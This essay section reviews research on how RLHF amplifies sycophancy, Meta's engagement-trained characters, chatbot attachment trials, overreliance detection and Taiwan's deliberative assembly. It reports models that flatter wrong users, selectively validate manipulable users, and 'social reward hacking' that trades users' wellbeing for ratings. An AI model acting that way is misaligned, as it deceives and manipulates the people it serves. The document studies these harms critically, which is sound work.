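Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences, using a reward model to predict those preferences and score the replies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this training makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong.

In an idealised version of the training, the odds of one reply against another change by a simple rule:

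odds after training = odds before training × exp(β × reward difference)

The reward difference is the first reply's score minus the second's, and β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. The example below uses invented numbers and β = 2, so multiplying the reward difference by β is the same as dividing it by 0.5.

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can either praise it or point out the flaw. Before training, it praises the plan 10% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the reward model scores praise one point lower than criticism, the odds after training become 1/9 × exp(−1/0.5), or about 0.015, and praise appears about 1.5% of the time. If the developer then adds a reward for user approval that gives praise a bonus of 1.5 points, praise scores half a point higher than criticism. The odds become 1/9 × exp(0.5/0.5), or about 0.30, and praise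 appears about 23% of the time.

| Approval bonus for praise | Reward difference | How often the model praises the bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 45% |

Two changes that each add a bonus of 0.75 would look harmless in separate tests, because each would leave praise at about 6%, which is lower than before training. Together they would raise it to 23%. This may explain why OpenAI's changes could look good individually and still go wrong when combined.

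Training harder doesn't help when the reward favours the wrong reply. With β doubled to 4, the model without an approval bonus would praise the plan only 0.2% of the time, but the model with a bonus of 1.5 would praise it 45% of the time.

The preference behind such a shift can be mild. In the most common type of reward model, a difference of 0.5 means that people choose the higher-scoring reply about 62% of the time. Strong reactions count for more than weak ones because the model learns from the logarithm of the odds. If people prefer flattery 60% of the time in each of nine comparisons but reject it 99% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly against flattery, and light training would reduce flattery.

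Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. A developer who looked only at the average across all questions could miss the ones on which the reward was making the model worse.

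They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief may reward a reply that agrees with it. If this conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings are an especially bad source of rewards, since they nearly always come from the person who asked.

The remedy the researchers derive is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would reduce praise from 23% to 10%, which is no better than before training and far worse than the 1.5% the model would reach without the approval bonus. The penalty also requires software that can detect when a reply agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. This may be feasible for a date in history but is much harder for a business plan. The researchers have not tested their version of the penalty in training,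 although earlier work found that a similar one reduced sycophancy.

Approval isn't the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of fairly small open models at different stages of training. Even models that had completed only the initial stage shifted towards an answer suggested in the question. Later training also made models more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user simply objected to it. This was already true of versions trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Removing approval from the rewards would therefore probably leave some sycophancy.

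### Fifteen generations of Meta's characters

While OpenAI was updating GPT-4o, Meta was deliberately training chatbots to be engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight afterwards.

In each cycle, Meta collected conversations, had annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, trained reward models on those choices, and used the reward models to train the next chatbot. It then ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one. The tests measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight public versions improved both. The largest gains were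 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth can be misleading, however, because it can rise when casual users leave.

Version 12 failed in its live test, where breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. A reward model based on users' conversations had rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A second reward model, based on internal conversations, rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. Training had made version 12 score better with one reward model without making it more engaging to people. It also used far too many emojis. Meta now treats a gap between the two reward models as a warning. It tries to keep the share of comparisons that a new version wins near 60%, and regards anything above 65% as unsafe. The next three versions did better, but one failure is weak evidence for an exact limit.

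The limit protects Meta from fooling itself about engagement. It wouldn't stop a version that people found engaging because it flattered them.

Meta's researchers also tried to learn directly from users' reactions and found several biases. People rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-up ratings would learn to ask fewer questions. This could be dangerous in medical advice, because the chatbot would be less likely to ask about allergies before answering. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when they and the chatbot were exchanging thanks and good wishes, and this rewarded flattery.

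Other biases came from the reward models. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model could predict a rating from the type alone, regardless of the reply. Reward models also relied too much on whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation. Meta decided not to use these signals directly in reinforcement learning. It uses predictions of whether someone will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select example replies for training.

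Correcting the reward model didn't always fix the chatbot's behavior. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the replies before scoring them, so emojis couldn't raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot imitated the emojis in earlier messages. Flattery might persist in the same way if the conversations used for training contain a lot of it.

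Contact with users revealed faults that matter to them. The chatbot often answered in English when someone wrote in Hindi, and the reward model had encouraged this by favouring English replies. After Meta collected examples from live use and retrained both models, the failure rate on a difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%. Meta needed to see users' messages and the chatbot's replies, which a count of thumbs-up ratings would not have included.

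### Engagement and safety

Engagement isn't a safety goal, because both benefit and harm can raise it. People return to a chatbot that solves their problems, and some return to one that tells them they are brilliant. OpenAI's spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. It often does, but someone who gets the right answer about tax from GOV.UK Chat has no reason to return the next day, so a lower return rate may be better for some systems.

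A sudden fall in engagement can still be useful evidence that an update has broken something, as it was with version 12. A chatbot also can't protect people who dislike it and leave for a less careful one. This is a serious reason to keep a safe product pleasant to use, but it doesn't justify choosing between versions by how often people return.

Commercial pressure makes the distinction hard to maintain. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year.

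Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, perhaps 100,000 people. They objected that they didn't have the same rapport with its successor, partly because of guardrails meant to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. In April 2025, the loudest complaints had been about GPT-4o's flattery. A developer that simply follows the loudest feedback could have kept the model's behavior or changed it, depending on the month. The users who wanted to keep GPT-4o deserved a hearing, but their attachment to it couldn't show whether the model was good for them.

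### Users who want to hear they are right

Training on feedback can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. In an experiment first published in 2024, Marcus Williams and others found that a model trained on user feedback could learn to target the users most susceptible to manipulation when their traits were visible to it. Such a model might behave well with nearly everyone, including most testers.

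Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, asked what happens when the model can't see what each user wants. They trained a small model on conversations with simulated users and rewarded it for making the users feel better. Some users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from none to half. They tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be in the wrong.

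The original model sided with at-fault posters 34% of the time. That figure rose by three or four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training, and did not change when there were none. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not about as well as before, but it had become more willing to side with both.

Asking for honesty gave posters almost no protection against sycophancy. Among posters who were at fault, the model's agreement rose by 11 points for those who had asked it to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who had not. Standard sycophancy tests barely detected the change.

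When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly singled out users who wanted validation, as in the earlier experiment. It endorsed these users at least 96% of the time, whatever they had done, and was stricter with other posters who were at fault.

The users in training were simulated by software, and the Oxford medical trial shows that simulated patients can differ greatly from real ones. These effects may therefore differ in size in a commercial chatbot. The mechanism is still plausible, and it makes memory more worrying, because a chatbot that remembers months of conversations can probably work out which users like to be told they are right. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

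### Training on users without meaning to

A developer that doesn't train on user ratings may still end up training on user approval, because people publish the chatbot replies they like and developers later collect web pages to train new models. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, argue that repeatedly releasing models in this way is a hidden form of reinforcement learning. They prove that training a model only on outputs that pass some check is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for outputs that pass and zero for the rest.

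The researchers tested the idea on three kinds of planning puzzle, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A small model attempted the puzzles, and they kept its correct solutions and trained the next generation on them. By the fifth generation, the model solved more than twice as many puzzles of each kind as it had at the start.

A computer can check whether a plan for moving blocks works. On the web, replies are selected by whether somebody wanted to share them, and nobody designed this selection or knows exactly what it rewards. It may favour correct code, but also flattering or outrageous replies, and so work against the developer's safety training. The experiment involved no real users, so it can't show how strong this effect is in the models people use.

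Choosing between finished models can have a similar effect. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the highest-scoring of several replies changes behaviour in much the same way as training on the scores. By the same reasoning, a company that makes several versions of a model and releases the one users return to most selects for whatever brings them back. HH was chosen this way, so removing only the thumbs-up reward might not have prevented the problem.

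### Using feedback with less risk

The safest use of feedback is to find out what to investigate. A complaint or a strange piece of praise can become a test that every later version has to pass. If people write that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe to them, someone should look into what it is telling people.

A developer that trains on approval should test how much its model flatters users at several strengths of the approval reward, and test again after combining that reward with other changes, because in the example the danger appeared only in the combination. The developer can also have some replies rated by people who didn't write the questions, and check the reward model against a second one built from different conversations, a check that Meta's version 12 would have failed before launch.

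The tests should include users who are wrong. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* suggests separately measuring how a model responds to users who are at fault, including those who ask for honesty, and reporting what mix of users the model learned from. A single sycophancy score can stay the same while users who are at fault get worse advice.

An A/B test needs at least one measure that can count against a popular model. A reviewer who doesn't know which version wrote a reply could check a sample for false claims that the model accepted or bad plans that it praised. The developer could also ask some users a few weeks later whether the advice worked out. Many won't respond, and those who do may not be typical, but they would give some evidence of how the advice turned out, which users can't yet know when they give a thumbs-up straight after reading it.

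The developer should decide how much flattery is acceptable before seeing users' ratings, and the people who enforce that limit shouldn't also be responsible for growth. If testers object to a model that users like, the developer should delay the launch until someone has tested the objection. For HH, that would have meant building a sycophancy test or finishing the one OpenAI was already working on.

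## Watching for harm that builds up over weeks of use

A model can pass a flattery test on every reply and still do harm over a month. Suppose a man who has just moved to a new city asks a chatbot for a week of cheap dinner plans, and it gives him good ones. A few days later he thanks it and asks if it enjoys their chats, and it says it likes hearing how the recipes turn out. Soon he is saving up stories from work to tell it, and it asks good questions about them. By the third week he talks to it every night until he falls asleep. When he says this is the best part of his day, it says it is glad to be there for him. In the fifth week he mentions that he has cancelled dinner with two old friends again because talking to the chatbot is easier. It replies that everyone needs a quiet night sometimes and asks about his day.

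Even the last reply would be reasonable for someone who had been out three nights in a row, but it is bad for this man because of the five weeks before it.

The story follows five stages that Picano and Niyato take from earlier research. A person first uses the chatbot as a tool, then credits it with thoughts and feelings, changes their behaviour to suit its social role, grows attached to it in daily life, and finally lets it replace other people. Many people ask a chatbot how it is and go no further, so the early stages are weak evidence that a person will reach the last one.

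### When the relationship changes what a person wants

If the chatbot's developer had asked the man each week whether he was satisfied, he would probably have said yes. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, explain why that would be a poor test of safety. Socioaffective alignment means making an AI system serve people's goals while taking account of how the system and its user influence each other. Developers usually assume that people have their goals before they use a model and that their feedback shows how well the model meets them. A long relationship with a chatbot can change both the goals and the feedback. The man wanted recipes in the first week and company in the fifth, and by then his fondness for the chatbot may have made him judge its replies more kindly. His ratings could have risen every week while he saw less of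 his friends.

Kirk and colleagues call one danger "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In the social version, a chatbot's warmth or flattery gets it longer chats or better ratings but harms the user's long-term wellbeing. Training on approval can produce this without anyone intending it, as it did with GPT-4o.

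Changing what someone wants isn't harmful in itself, since good teachers and friends do it too. Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts that a developer has to settle: between what users want now and what is good for them later, between guiding their choices and taking those choices over, and between the comfort of AI company and the need for human company. They accept that it is hard to tell legitimate influence from undue influence. A developer could partly check for undue influence by asking people at the start how they want to use a chatbot, then asking again after a few days without it. Both answers would have some bias, but if both differed from how a person used the chatbot day to day, the developer would have a reason to look further.

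The essay makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment, and it calls for research on real people. Two large trials from the same year provide some of that research.

### What four weeks of conversation did

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. OpenAI describes the trial as designed to identify the causal effects of particular features and kinds of use. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them all to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice, and some spoke to a more expressive one. Some chose their own topics, while others got a daily personal question, such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical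 events shaped technology. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", which means compulsive use with bad consequences.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all groups over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". But participants chose how long to talk, so random assignment doesn't rule out other causes for this difference. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week could have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. Adjusting for their initial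 loneliness wouldn't correct for that.

The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random. The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports that people who spoke to the chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time. But the voices also made people use the chatbot for longer, an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with typing. Comparing people with equal use therefore undoes some of the randomisation, because someone who chooses to type for ten minutes may differ from someone who chooses to talk for ten. An apparently revised abstract on MIT's website reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions, though the link between heavier voluntary use and worse outcomes remains.

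The expressive voice raised daily use by about 40% with no detectable increase in loneliness. This is mild evidence that time spent using the AI isn't by itself the cause of loneliness, but use rose by less than two minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial can't show what three hours a day would do.

A companion study linked ChatGPT conversations with surveys of the users, according to the MIT Media Lab. Fortune reports that it covered nearly 40 million interactions. A sample that large makes the correlations more precise, but their causes can't be determined from its size.

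Spending a lot of time with a chatbot can also be harmless. Fang and colleagues cite research on video games in which heavily involved players did better than lonely people who played more casually. Similarly, someone who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes a day and has stopped phoning his brother may be doing worse than someone who practises Spanish with one for two hours a day.

Another trial directly tested whether a chatbot's friendliness makes people attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk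 to these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. If it shrank steadily, a one-week test would have shown a gap of more than 9 points, and a developer who chose a personality from that test would have overestimated its lasting appeal. People did not find the warm versions any more helpful.

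People grew more attached to the warm versions even as their liking for them faded. Those who talked to the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and the difference grew over the month. Most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The warm versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship. The strongest effects came from moderately warm versions, which behaved much like the typical model released in 2025, so these effects may be relevant to ordinary chatbots as well as companion apps.

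Kirk and colleagues treat wanting something more while liking it less as a possible sign of dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who got a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and the 23% probably includes people whose ratings barely moved, because the researchers sorted everyone into one of four patterns.

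Despite this attachment, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which is good evidence against a large average effect over four weeks. This does not rule out rare, severe harm, because if one person in 100 got worse by a full standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations.

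The choice of topic had a small effect. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. To find out whether emotional conversations did harm or merely failed to help, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate trial who had talked to the model only once. The emotional group was no worse off than these people, and the political group was slightly better off. This suggests that emotional conversations merely failed to help, but the evidence is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

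### Looking for reliance in conversations

A trial can show that a chatbot's design is risky, but finding out which of its millions of users are in trouble requires examining their conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes a way to do this that separates reliance from harm. It lists 14 behaviours that may point to overreliance, such as letting the chatbot judge one's feelings or insisting that nobody else can take its place, and separately lists 35 harms, including distress and lost confidence.

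The researchers applied both lists to 114 chat histories from 110 adults who used the companion services Character.AI and Replika, after excluding histories that were only role-play. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2% of the histories and evidence of harm in 10.5%. The behaviours include talking about one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which is what these services are for, so the larger figure is less alarming than it sounds. Just five histories contained 60.7% of the messages with signs of reliance.

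The study is weak evidence about gradual harm. Only 63 participants' files had usable dates and times, and half of those covered no more than about two and a half hours. Reliance and harm also overlap partly by definition, since the harms include dependency and attachment.

The researchers then tested whether open language models could find the 14 behaviours. At least one set-up worked reasonably well for 12 of them. The models missed every example of the other two, which were compulsively returning to the chatbot and feeling no need to talk to other people. These two behaviours are close to the last stage of the man's story, but the histories contained only six examples of the two combined.

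Even the good results would be worse in live use, because most of these behaviours are far rarer than in the test sets, which had one real example for every four other messages. Among 12,726 user messages, annotators found 16 in which the user claimed that only the chatbot would do. If a detector caught 90% of such claims and wrongly flagged 2.5% of other messages, nine out of ten of its flags in the test would be correct. Across all 12,726 messages, it would raise about 330 flags, of which about 14 would be correct.

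The researchers recommend looking for recurring patterns instead of isolated messages, but this only partly solves the problem. With the same detector, someone who wrote 100 harmless messages a week would collect two or three false flags. A rule that counted flags without adjusting for the number of messages would single out people who write a lot, and so would again treat intense use as harmful.

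People also have good reason to object to this kind of monitoring, however accurate it is, because it requires software to track some of the most private things they write, possibly for months. *From Reliance to Overreliance* warns that companies could keep the results as profiles of their users and exploit those profiles to increase engagement. Marketing departments would also find it valuable to know which customers are too attached to leave.

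It is also unclear who should decide when an attachment is unhealthy. People with few others to turn to may have the most to lose from a chatbot that keeps steering them elsewhere. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users grieved, which shows that they valued what they lost but doesn't show that it was bad for them.

These objections are strong enough to rule out tracking everyone by default. A developer can learn whether a design is harmful from volunteers who fill in questionnaires, without reading anyone's chats. Tracking individuals is easier to defend on a companion app if users choose it, can see and delete the results, and can still use the app if they refuse. The company should also have to keep the results away from the people who work on engagement.

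### Planning several replies ahead

Picano and Niyato propose building the tracking into the chatbot, so that it chooses each reply partly for its effect on the rest of the relationship. They call their method shielded trajectory sampling.

The software looks for four cues in each message, such as signs that the user credits it with feelings or is withdrawing from other people. From the cues so far, it estimates how likely the user is to be at each of the five stages. Because it can't predict how a particular person will react, it uses three models of the user, which differ in how readily the person moves between stages and in how the software interprets the cues. In all three, the user is more likely to move to the next stage if the software encourages companionship, and more likely to move back a stage if it points them towards other people.

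It then considers plans of between two and seven replies. Each reply can encourage companionship, agree with the user, stick to the task, challenge what the user has said, or point the user towards other people. For each plan, the software calculates the chance of keeping the user out of the last stage for eight turns, assuming that it gives the most protective reply once the plan runs out. A plan passes if

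min over θ of P_θ(user stays out of the last stage) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is one of the three user models and δ is the risk the designers accept, such as 5%. The plan therefore has to be safe enough even for the model that predicts the worst outcome. The software may give a reply only if at least one passing plan begins with it. In the man's fifth week, it might have to rule out another warm reply because no later replies could make up for it.

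To choose among the remaining replies, the software weights every passing plan by its chance of staying safe multiplied by exp(usefulness). For each reply, it then adds up the weights of the plans that begin with it. In this example, the usefulness scores are Picano and Niyato's, and the chances of staying safe are invented.

| Passing plan | Chance of staying safe | Usefulness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
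| Encourage companionship, then point to other people | 0.96 | 1.25 | 3.35 |
| Stick to the task twice | 0.96 | 1.20 | 3.19 |
| Stick to the task, then challenge | 0.97 | 1.05 | 2.77 |
| Stick to the task, then point to other people | 0.98 | 0.85 | 2.29 |

The software starts by sticking to the task because the three plans that begin that way have a combined weight of 8.25, even though the single plan with the highest weight begins with encouragement. This leaves it more safe ways to continue. After the user's next message, it updates its estimates and plans again. With seven replies there are 78,125 possible plans, so a neural network learns to approximate the totals.

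Picano and Niyato tested the method on 600 simulated 30-turn conversations and compared it with a simpler filter that uses the conversation history but checks only one turn ahead. The two methods' replies were about equally useful. With δ at 5%, the following shares of simulated users reached the last stage.

| How well protective replies work | Replies planned | Planner | Simpler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
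| Well | 2 | 2.67% | 3.33% |
| Well | 7 | 0.17% | 0.50% |
| Less well | 2 | 2.67% | 17.83% |
| Less well | 7 | 0.17% | 9.00% |

Planning ahead mattered most when a mistake was hard to undo. If protective replies worked well, the simpler filter was nearly as good.

None of these users were real. The researchers set up the simulation with messages written by a language model, and used 177 real messages from WildChat only to check how well software recognised the cues. The simulated relationships also deteriorated implausibly fast. A chatbot that always gave the most useful reply brought 99.8% of its users to the last stage within 30 turns, which real people could get through in an evening. The percentages therefore can't predict how many real users the method would protect.

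The safety check also assumes that the same type of reply is the most protective for everyone at every stage, but people are less predictable than that. In one history in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, and she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

In Picano and Niyato's simulation, the software's best estimate of the user's stage was wrong on about 44% of turns even when it kept a record of the conversation, and on about 65% when it used only the latest message. Keeping less of the conversation would protect users' privacy but make the software worse at detecting trouble.

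### What to measure and when to step in

A developer should first ask users how lonely they feel, how often they see other people, and whether they wish they used the chatbot less, because it can't learn these things from their conversations. It should ask separately how much they enjoy the chatbot and how much they would miss it, since one rose while the other fell for some people in the British trial. The developer can use time spent on the chatbot to help decide whom to ask, but it shouldn't count that time as harm.

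Nobody has established how long such a study needs to be. Four weeks was enough to see the appeal of a warm chatbot fade, but friendships can take much longer to lapse. A reasonable plan would be to question people at the start, after one, three and six months, and again some weeks after they stop using the chatbot.

The comparison group should come from random assignment. New users could get the new version, a plainer one, or access a few months later. Taking a companion away from people who already rely on it could harm them, so the developer could instead offer a random half of them a less personal setting. It could then compare everyone who got the offer, whether or not they accepted it, with everyone who didn't.

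Each group needs roughly 16/d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,600 people per group, and detecting one as small as the effect of emotional topics in the British trial takes about 4,400. A company with millions of users can manage this, but a small companion app may need to join a shared study. Severe harms could still occur while the study runs, so someone independent has to watch for warning signs and have the power to stop it.

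As in a staged release, the developer should decide in advance what would make it change the product for everyone, such as how far users' contact with friends has fallen. It also needs a separate rule for when to step in with one person. *From Reliance to Overreliance* suggests matching the response to the behaviour. If users keep asking the chatbot to judge their feelings, it can ask for their own view first. If they treat it as their only support, it can bring up other people. The researchers did not test these proposals, so a developer should try them on a random share of users before adopting them.

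If the detector is wrong, a gentle question does little damage, but cutting off access or alerting a third party can do a great deal. The researchers argue that automated detection alone should never justify such drastic steps. Some help requires no tracking. When the man wrote that he had cancelled dinner again, the chatbot could have asked, based on that message alone, whether he wanted to find another evening for it.

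## Giving affected people a say in what counts as safe

The two friends whose dinners the man cancelled had never used his chatbot, so its developer had no feedback from them.

More data wouldn't settle what the chatbot should have done, either. One friend might want it to urge him to go out, and the other might think software shouldn't comment on his friendships. The three-case test for harms also requires someone to decide whether three cases would be tolerable. So far the developer has made that decision, although the harms happen to other people.

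### How much power people get

Suppose a city wants an AI system to rank applicants for social housing. Housing officers will use the system, but its rankings will affect the applicants. The city can involve the applicants in several ways, which differ mainly in what the city can still do if they disagree.

The city can inform applicants that software ranks their applications and explain how to complain, which lets them protest but gives them no part in choosing the rules. It can consult them by asking for their opinions before it decides, but it can ignore the answers. It can also have a group of applicants deliberate, which means studying the evidence, questioning experts and arguing with one another before giving their views. Their advice is then better informed and more embarrassing to ignore, but the city can still reject it. The city shares the decision only if applicants can outvote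 or block it, for example through seats on the board that approves the ranking rules.

The organiser of a deliberation usually chooses the question, the experts and what happens afterwards. A good deliberation can still easily be mistaken for shared power, because the participants work hard and often reach a clear result.

People don't need a vote on a problem as minor as a confusing button, but if a system can cause them to lose their homes, it would be hard to justify giving them no more than a questionnaire.

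### Civic AI and the "6-Pack of Care"

Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister until 2024, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI have developed a set of principles for this kind of participation. They call the approach Civic AI and the principles the "6-Pack of Care". A podcast (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2025) introduced the approach and a book the two were writing.

The principles come from care ethics, and especially from the political theorist Joan Tronto. Care ethics starts from the fact that people depend on one another. It focuses on who needs something, who should respond and whether the response helped, while many moral theories focus on which rule to follow or which outcome is best. In Tronto's first four phases of care, someone notices a need, takes responsibility for it, does the work, and then finds out how the person receiving the care responds. Because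 of the fourth phase, carers can't judge on their own whether they have succeeded. A nurse who brings a meal that the patient can't swallow has more to do, however good the food is. The fifth phase, "caring with", concerns the trust and solidarity that let a whole society keep caring.

*Civic AI*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, matches five of the principles to these phases and adds symbiosis as a sixth. In a talk at Oxford in March 2026, Tang turned the principles into questions a community could ask about a system. The last column below applies them to the imaginary housing system.

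| Principle | Question | What the city and its developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Whom have we failed to notice? | Talk to people who gave up on applying, before building anything |
| Responsibility | Who answers for a failure? | Name an official who has the power and money to fix it |
| Competence | Can others check the process, and do failures stay small? | Allow outside audits, and run the system alongside the old process first |
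| Responsiveness | Can people it harms force a repair? | Offer appeals that can change a ranking, and publish the repairs |
| Solidarity | Can organisations work together, and leave? | Use open standards, so that the city can change supplier and keep its records |
| Symbiosis | Can the system hand over its work or shut down? | Fix its purpose and an end date, and ask residents before extending either |

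For the last of these, Tang borrows the idea of a *kami*, a spirit in Japanese tradition that belongs to one place. The kami of a river doesn't manage the forest. Likewise, a system that ranks housing applications shouldn't gradually start advising the police.

Competence covers much of what careful developers already do through testing and staged release. Responsiveness and symbiosis require more, because few companies let the people they harm force a repair, and few plan for a successful product to end. Tang treats all six principles as a minimum for any system that serves a democratic community. But they contain no thresholds, so a developer could interview a dozen people and claim to be attentive, and the principles would give no way to determine whether that was enough. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the approach as unfinished and as an addition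 to existing work on alignment.

Tang also repeats Tronto's warning that colonial rulers described what they did as care. A well-meaning developer who decides what lonely users need without asking them, and then builds it, could make a similar mistake.

### Taiwan's assembly

Tang's main example is a citizens' assembly held while Tang was minister. In Tang's account, advertisements across Taiwan's internet were using deepfakes of celebrities to sell fake investments in 2024, and the government wanted to stop them without censorship. It gathered 447 citizens online, and 85% of them endorsed a package of measures. Tang adds that the other 15% said they could live with it. Tang says the package became law and advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year "because we gave people a voice".

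The official records support parts of this account. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of 0.9%. The organisers chose participants from the respondents to match the population by gender, age and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately.

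*Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) describes an online deliberation held on the afternoon of 23 March 2024 in 44 groups of about ten people. Participants had a handbook that seven experts had reviewed, and watched two short videos. Software managed speaking time and encouraged quiet members to talk. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of experts. In total, 436 people stayed throughout and answered the same survey before and after.

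Scam advertising wasn't one of the assembly's main topics. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four questions, all about how large platforms should handle false or AI-generated information and who should regulate them. The ministry's results also show support for each statement separately rather than for a package. The starting figures below come from subtracting the ministry's reported changes from the final figures.

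| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should impose large fines for harmful misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should detect AI-generated content | 86.4% | 89% |
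| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The 85% is therefore a fair summary of several answers, but support was higher for most of them before deliberation. Since 85.3% wanted platforms to have primary responsibility and 86.2% wanted the government to have it, at least 71% must have agreed with both. The assembly had met partly to choose between self-regulation and government supervision, but the survey let people support both.

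The last row is better evidence that the afternoon changed participants' views. More than a quarter of them stopped supporting a popular demand after discussing it. The ministry would have concluded from an ordinary poll that the public firmly backed disclosure. There was no comparison group, though, so the videos or the experts may have mattered more than the discussion.

The participants were also unusual. About 88% had a college or graduate degree, and nearly 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for 54%. Weighting the results by age, gender and region wouldn't correct for this. Tang describes victims who had never heard the word "deepfake". Such people were probably less likely than others to answer an official text message and spend an afternoon on a video call about AI.

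### Whether the assembly reduced the scams

The legislature passed the fraud prevention bill on 12 July, less than four months after the assembly (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). According to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, the law's requirements for advertising platforms include checking advertisers' identities, removing fraudulent advertisements quickly and publishing an annual transparency report.

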